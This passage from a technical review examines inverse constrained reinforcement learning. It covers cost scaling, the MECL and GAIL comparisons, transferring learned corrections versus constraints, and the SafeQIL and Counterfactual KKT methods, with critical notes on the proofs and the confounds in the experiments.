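G(c, λ) = min over π of [J(π_E) − λJ_c(π_E)] − [J(π) − λJ_c(π)].

Here λ and c appear only as a product, so G(c, λ) = G(λc, 1). Suppose the class F of cost functions is closed under scaling, meaning that if c is in F, so is λc for every λ ≥ 0. Then fixing λ = 1 does not change the maximum of G, because any value G(c, λ) is also reached by the cost function λc with λ = 1. The maximization over λ is therefore unnecessary, which reduces the three nested optimizations to two.

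A second part of the theorem covers costs that are weighted sums of fixed features, with weights of either sign. For these costs, any solution of the standard inverse reinforcement learning game also solves the constraint game. The proof swaps the order of the minimum and the maximum, which requires the set of achievable feature totals to be convex and compact. The proof incorrectly takes this set to be a product of separate ranges, one per feature, but an agent that could spend all its time on either of two bridges cannot spend all its time on both. The set is still convex and compact in a finite MDP, so the conclusion holds there.

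A network with a sigmoid output violates the scaling condition. Its cost, 1 − ζ, never exceeds 1, so doubling a cost of 0.8 gives a cost outside the class. The policy in the three-route world therefore could not match the expert until λ rose above 1.

A linear output layer solves the problem, because multiplying its weights by λ multiplies the cost by λ. A Leaky ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and shrinks negative ones, works too. The penalty −log ζ in the GAIL variant also ranges from zero to infinity, which helps explain how that baseline could match the expert in 2021 without a multiplier.

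The theorem describes the optimum of the game but does not show that alternating updates will find it. It also does not ensure that an agent without a budget will satisfy a soft constraint. For example, the expert uses a budget of 0.5 by taking the fast route half the time and the middle route otherwise. The right multiplier is 1, which lowers the fast route's net reward to 1, the same as the middle route's. An agent without a budget is then indifferent and could take the fast route every time. A small entropy bonus would make it split its choices about equally, but a budget would directly limit how often it takes the fast route. Hard constraints avoid this problem because a cost that is larger than necessary does no harm on the original task.

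A class closed under scaling contains arbitrarily large costs, so it is not compact, and the 2023 guarantee for the three-player game no longer applies. Hugessen and colleagues reply that the guarantee generally doesn't cover neural networks anyway.

### The test against MECL

In the full version of the method, the constraint step minimizes

E_expert[c] − E_policy[c] + 0.1 · E_expert[c²].

The printed loss reverses the signs of the first two terms, but the pseudocode has them right. The last term is the L2 penalty, which keeps costs low on the expert's data. If the policy visits a state-action pair with frequency p and the expert visits it with a lower frequency e, this loss is smallest at c = 5(p/e − 1). A pair that the policy visits twice as often as the expert does gets a cost of 5. If the expert never visits a pair, the pair's cost keeps rising until the policy stops visiting it, whether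 or not the pair is safe.

The method also uses separate value networks, or critics, for reward and cost, as the 2021 method did. The learner periodically resets the last layer of its networks, because networks trained for a long time on early data can lose the ability to adapt. When it uses both techniques, it resets only the cost critic. A basic version has none of these additions and clips the cost to between 0 and 20.

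Hugessen and colleagues trained both versions on the five MuJoCo tasks of the 2022 benchmark, with five seeds and 5 million steps per run. They compared the results with those from the benchmark's own code for MECL and the GAIL variant. The comparison used the mean, the median, the interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the results) and the average shortfall from the expert, all with 95 percent confidence intervals.

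| Comparison | Feasible reward | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version against MECL | Generally higher, not always significantly | Significantly lower on three of four statistics |
| Full version against MECL | Significantly higher on all four | Significantly lower on three of four |
| Basic version against GAIL variant | No significant difference | Generally lower |
| Full version against GAIL variant | Significantly higher except on the median | Significantly lower except on the median |

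These results pool all five tasks. On three of them, at least one version of the new method had a reward interval entirely above MECL's, with a similar violation rate. On the other two, the intervals overlapped for both reward and violation rate. Results varied widely between seeds for every method.

Most of the gain over the basic version came from the L2 penalty, especially on Walker. Separate critics and resets did not help alone, but together they added a little. Hugessen and colleagues tuned only the constraint network's learning rate for each task, trying two values. This is a practical advantage over earlier methods, which needed many task-specific settings.

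Another experiment used the benchmark's HalfCheetah demonstrations in which 20, 50 or 80 percent of the trajectories violate the constraint. The full version earned more than MECL at every level, but the difference was significant only at 20 percent. Both methods had violation rates near zero, while the GAIL variant earned no feasible reward. The plots show the interquartile mean, which largely excludes the best and worst of five seeds, so a single unsafe run could go unnoticed.

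The comparison with MECL is seriously confounded because MECL trains its policy with PPO, while the new method uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience and includes an entropy bonus in its value estimates. Some or all of the improvement could come from SAC. Hugessen and colleagues tried to build a SAC version of the Lagrangian method, testing six combinations of learning rates for 3 million steps each, but none worked consistently across the tasks. A changing multiplier and a changing cost may be hard to train together, or this implementation may just have needed more work. Kim and colleagues got a similar method to work with SAC in 2023, with the help of behaviour cloning and other additions.

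The original benchmark scores don't have this confound because MECL and the GAIL variant both used PPO. MECL scored higher on three tasks and the GAIL variant on two, so the results don't show that the multiplier is either necessary or harmful. Hugessen and colleagues claim only that their approach is competitive, and say they cannot conclude that it is better in every case.

### Reusing a correction on a new task

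The learned cost acts as a correction to the reward. In their survey, Liu and colleagues objected that this correction, like any fixed penalty, may be too small for a new task. They also considered turning it back into a constraint. They argued that the correction equals λ times the true cost, so recovering the cost requires the optimal λ, and finding that λ amounts to solving the original constrained problem. It is therefore unclear whether learning a correction first is any simpler.

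Hugessen and colleagues answer that the exact scale of the cost does not matter. The learner can use the correction as the cost function of a constrained MDP in a new task and adjust a new multiplier to set the right scale for that task.

This answer seems right for a hard constraint, because the budget is zero on any scale and the learner doesn't need the old λ. In the survey's example above, the penalty is 1.5 and the forbidden path earns 2 more than the safe one on the new task, so any new multiplier above 1.33 makes the agent avoid the forbidden path. For a soft constraint, the budget must be on the same scale as the learned cost. If the expert used its whole budget, the learner can estimate that budget as the expert's total learned cost in the demonstrations, without knowing λ.

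Rescaling cannot correct errors in the shape of the cost. If the network assigns small costs to safe behaviour, a growing multiplier λ magnifies those too. Rescaling also reintroduces the constrained policy step, because the learner can infer the constraint without λ but needs λ each time it applies the constraint to a new task.

### Efficiency against transfer

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches in theory and in experiments. They call learning a correction "inverse reward correction". Their theory covers finite worlds in which the learner can query any state-action pair, and receives a sampled next state and the expert's choice of action. With S states, A actions, a largest reward R and a target error ε, the number of samples that guarantees this error is at most of order

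4γ²R²SA / [(1 − γ)⁴ε²] for a reward correction,

γ²σ²SA / [(1 − γ)⁶ε²] for a constraint,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The constraint bound has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 at γ = 0.7 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The quantity σ is also large when some action is only slightly better or worse than the expert's, which can raise the bound much further.

A correction only has to make the expert's actions the best ones. A constraint learner needs the extra samples because it also has to find out, for each action the expert avoids, whether that action would have earned more than the expert did. If so, the action must be forbidden, since otherwise the expert would have taken it. If not, Yue and colleagues require the learned cost to add no penalty. In the three-route world, this rule assigns a cost to the fast route but not to the slow one. Forbidding the slow route would also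 be consistent with the expert's behaviour, so the rule favours small constraints.

Both formulas are upper bounds, but the error is in a reward in one and in a cost in the other. They show that the available guarantee is better for reward correction, but not that constraint learning must need more data.

Yue and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint, when transferred, keeps the agent out of any state-action pair that, in both the old and the new environment, is forbidden and would earn more than the expert's behaviour. The guarantee does not cover pairs that would earn more than the expert's behaviour only under the new reward, which is where a constraint learned from one task is most likely to have gaps.

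A fixed correction has no such guarantee, as a small grid example shows. The goal is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.7, and the direct route passes through a forbidden cell. A correction of −3 on that cell makes the agent go around it, because the direct route is then worth 1.9 and the detour 2.4. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and some moves are random. With the same correction, the direct route is now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.0, so the agent goes through the forbidden cell.

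The same example also supports Hugessen and colleagues' answer. Doubling the correction to −6 lowers the direct route's value to 3.8, so the agent takes the detour again. A new multiplier would set this scale automatically.

The experiments used four 7-by-7 grids with three seeds. Between the source and target environments, the reward at the goal rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 or 15, depending on the grid, and the share of random moves rose from 5 to 10 percent. Reward correction converged faster on the source grids, but its policies entered forbidden cells on the target grids. The learned constraints kept the agent safe there, and its reward approached the expert's.

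With a soft constraint on one of the grids, the correction became unsafe once the goal's reward rose from 1 to 1.6, while the learned cost stayed safe up to 2, the highest value tested. A learned soft constraint can still fail when the dynamics change. In another example, the true cost of a cell is 1 and the limit is 0.8 (ignoring discounting, which affects both equally). A learned cost of 0.85 is enough to rule out the cell. If the dynamics then change so that the agent reaches the cell only 90 percent of the time, the learned total falls to 0.765, which is allowed even though the true total of 0.9 exceeds the limit.

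On HalfCheetah, Yue and colleagues used Hugessen and colleagues' basic version as the correction method. It learned safe behaviour sooner than the constraint learner, but its correction failed to prevent violations in the target environment, where the learned constraint did better. The target environment multiplied rewards by 1.1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every observation. A 10 percent increase in reward seems unlikely to outweigh a well-learned penalty, so the noise may have mattered more, but Yue and colleagues did not vary the two separately.

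None of these tests gave the transferred correction a new multiplier. The tests show that adding a fixed correction to a new reward is unsafe, which Hugessen and colleagues do not dispute. Training a third agent with the same correction and an adjustable multiplier would test their claim.

### A Q-learning method without a constraint

In February 2026, Papadopoulos and Vouros introduced SafeQIL, which has neither a multiplier nor an explicit constraint set. It builds caution into the Q-values, the estimates of how much an action will earn in total. A classifier ζ(s) estimates how likely a state is to belong to the demonstrations. Each step then counts as

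ζ(s) · r(s,a) + (1 − ζ(s)) · log ζ(s).

The agent receives the task reward in familiar states and mostly a penalty in unfamiliar ones. Unlike the GAIL variant's r + log ζ, this formula also shrinks the task reward when ζ is low. At ζ = 0.1, a task reward of 20 counts as only 2, and the penalty of 2.07 cancels it, whereas the GAIL variant would leave a net reward of 17.7.

SafeQIL also limits Q-values outside the demonstrations. For an unfamiliar state, it finds the most similar demonstrated state and penalizes any Q-value above the estimate for the demonstrated action there. (The published formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, meaning the least similar one, but this is probably a misprint.) The agent can still earn a good Q-value by returning to familiar states, so it has an incentive to recover after a mistake. But the method applies this limit to unfamiliar states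 whether or not the expert had a reason to avoid them.

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested it on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with known safety costs. In two of them, a simple robot travels to goals among hazards or moves in circles within boundaries. In the other two, a car presses buttons or pushes a box. Each method learned from 40 demonstrations that people recorded with a keyboard, and the scores are averages over three seeds. The comparison included VICRL, the 2021 method under two groups of settings, and a GAIL method that uses SAC and ignores the task reward. Each table cell gives reward, then cost.

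| Method | Goal | Circle | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 5.3; 34 | 27.1; 29 | −3.8; 70 | −0.6; 57 |
| 2021 method, first settings | 23.2; 63 | 28.4; 178 | 0.3; 222 | 0.0; 203 |
| 2021 method, second settings | −0.5; 43 | 8.2; 34 | −15.8; 146 | 1.2; 179 |
| VICRL | 21.9; 63 | 26.3; 5 | −14.1; 35 | −9.1; 56 |
| GAIL with SAC | 7.2; 45 | 11.9; 34 | 0.1; 98 | 0.8; 88 |
| SAC, no constraint | 27.5; 49 | 58.8; 392 | 19.5; 299 | 1.5; 245 |
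| Human demonstrators | 11.4; 0 | 24.3; 0 | 14.1; 0 | 7.5; 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than the 2021 method on every task. On Goal, the 2021 method under its first settings scored almost the same as plain PPO with those settings (a reward of 23.6 and a cost of 61), so its constraint apparently had no effect.

SafeQIL's results are weak in absolute terms. On Goal, it cut cost by 30 percent compared with unconstrained SAC but also cut reward by 81 percent. On Button and Push its reward was negative, so part of its safety may come from doing little of the task. VICRL was clearly better on Circle, with much lower cost and about the same reward. The human demonstrators had no violations on any task and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four.

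The differences between seeds are also large. SafeQIL's cost on Button was 70 with a standard deviation of 73. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the upper limit on Q-values, the average cost on Goal fell from 34 to 29, but its standard deviation rose from 3 to 14. They conclude that the limit makes safety more consistent, which is plausible but hard to establish with three seeds. They also tuned each method to improve the trade-off between reward and true cost, but a user who doesn't know the constraint can't measure the true cost. SafeQIL uses SAC while the two constraint-learning baselines use PPO, so the choice of RL algorithm confounds the comparison, as it does in Hugessen and colleagues' work.

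### Counterfactual KKT

SafeQIL still has to run its policy during training, which could be dangerous outside a simulator. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced Counterfactual KKT, which learns a constraint from recorded safe demonstrations alone. In 2021, Anwar and colleagues had suggested learning from recorded data as a next step. Counterfactual KKT replaces trial and error with a dynamics model, a neural network trained on the expert's recorded transitions to predict the next state.

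The constraint network outputs a score g that is positive for forbidden state-action pairs and zero or negative for allowed ones. It learns partly from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at a constrained optimum under standard assumptions. If an expert could gain reward by changing an action slightly but doesn't, either the dynamics or an active constraint must be preventing the change. The loss penalizes steps where neither explains the expert's choice. It also penalizes positive scores on the expert's data, nonzero constraint multipliers away from the boundary, and scores far from zero.

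The exact KKT conditions link every step of a trajectory to the next. Training with these links produced infinite or undefined losses on two tasks and very low rewards on the others, so Zhang and colleagues treat each step separately. Their method therefore uses the KKT conditions as the basis for a training signal but does not solve them.

The second source is a supply of synthetic unsafe behaviour:

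1. Take a window of 24 steps from a demonstration and add random noise to its actions, 64 times over.
2. Use the dynamics model to predict the results of both the original and the altered actions from the same starting state.
3. Add up the reward over the window, plus an estimate of the future reward from the final state.
4. Keep the altered sequences that score higher than the expert's, and train the network to give them a positive average score.

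A short proof supports this selection. It assumes that the expert is optimal and that the dynamics model and the estimate of future reward are exact. If an altered sequence scored higher and every step in it was allowed, the expert could have earned more reward by following it and then continuing safely. An optimal expert would not have missed that reward, so at least one step in the higher-scoring sequence must be forbidden. This is the same inference as in the example of the two bridges, applied to short stretches of behaviour.

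The selection rule also helps prevent over-conservative constraints, because a safe route that earns less than the expert's never enters the unsafe data. But the proof shows only that some step in the sequence is forbidden, while the loss raises the average score of the whole sequence, so safe steps leading to a forbidden bridge could also receive positive scores.

Zhang and colleagues checked the selected sequences against the true constraints on five MuJoCo tasks. Between 92 and 100 percent of the sequences contained a violation, and between 75 and 100 percent of all their states were forbidden. On HalfCheetah, the robot needs time to reach the forbidden region. None of the sequences violated the constraint at the first step, but 83 percent did by the last, so shorter sequences would miss such constraints.

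### Results with recorded data

The main baseline was ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns constraints from recorded data but needs a second data set with possibly unsafe behaviour. On four two-dimensional mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, where 1 is a perfect match. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE and 0.38 for SMODICE, an imitation method adapted to the task. On every maze, a planner spent a smaller share of time steps in forbidden regions when it used Counterfactual KKT's maps than when it used ICSDICE's. The share fell from 17 to 4 percent on one maze and from 14 to 8 percent on another.

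On the MuJoCo tasks, the constraint learner received 50,000 expert transitions, and the baselines received 200,000 suboptimal ones as well. The table gives the number of forbidden steps per 1,000-step episode, averaged over ten seeds.

| Robot and forbidden behaviour | ICSDICE | SMODICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: forward speed above 0.5 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 2.8 |
| Ant: total speed of four joints above 1 | 82.3 | 124.2 | 15.3 |
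| Hopper: foot angle above 0.3 | 110.6 | 82.9 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah: x below −3 | 83.0 | 313.1 | 54.3 |
| Walker: forward speed above 1 | 170.1 | 37.6 | 74.3 |

Counterfactual KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on all five tasks and earned more reward on two (Ant with limited joint speeds, and Hopper). SMODICE was safer on Walker but earned much less reward. The improvement on HalfCheetah is uncertain because the gap of 29 steps is only slightly larger than its standard error.

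To train the policies behind these scores, Zhang and colleagues used the 200,000 suboptimal transitions, after removing those that the learned constraint forbade. This filter replaces the constrained policy step and needs no multiplier. Someone with only safe demonstrations could learn the constraint this way but would need another method to train the policy.

Neither source of training signal works well alone. Trained only on the synthetic data, the network ranked forbidden states above allowed ones fairly well, but its threshold was so strict that it rejected every transition in the suboptimal data. Trained only with the KKT loss, it allowed too much on four of the five tasks and ranked states only slightly better than chance on average. The full method set a much better threshold, though it still forbade more than the true constraint on every task. For example, on the Hopper it allowed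 24 percent of the suboptimal transitions when 45 percent were safe.

A good policy again did not require an accurate constraint. On the Hopper and the Ant with limited joint speeds, the full method ranked a random forbidden state above a random allowed one only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its policies still had far fewer violations than those of the baselines.

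If a designer knows the form of the constraint and is missing only a number, they can calculate it more directly from the learned dynamics. From a single demonstration, this method put the HalfCheetah's boundary at −2.98, and the true value was −3. For an Ant with the same boundary, it gave −2.05. Zhang and colleagues link this error to demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions less well.

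Counterfactual KKT also needs a reward whose slope is known, because the KKT conditions compare slopes. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the HalfCheetah's reward with a network trained only to predict its value, the policy averaged 134 forbidden steps per episode. Training the network to match the reward's slope as well reduced this to 51, but required the true slopes.

The paper compares against MECL only in a side experiment on the benchmark's HalfCheetah, using the KKT loss without the synthetic data. That version had fewer violations and higher feasible reward than MECL and the binary classifier, and did about as well as the GAIL variant. Neither 2026 paper uses Hugessen and colleagues' full method as a baseline.
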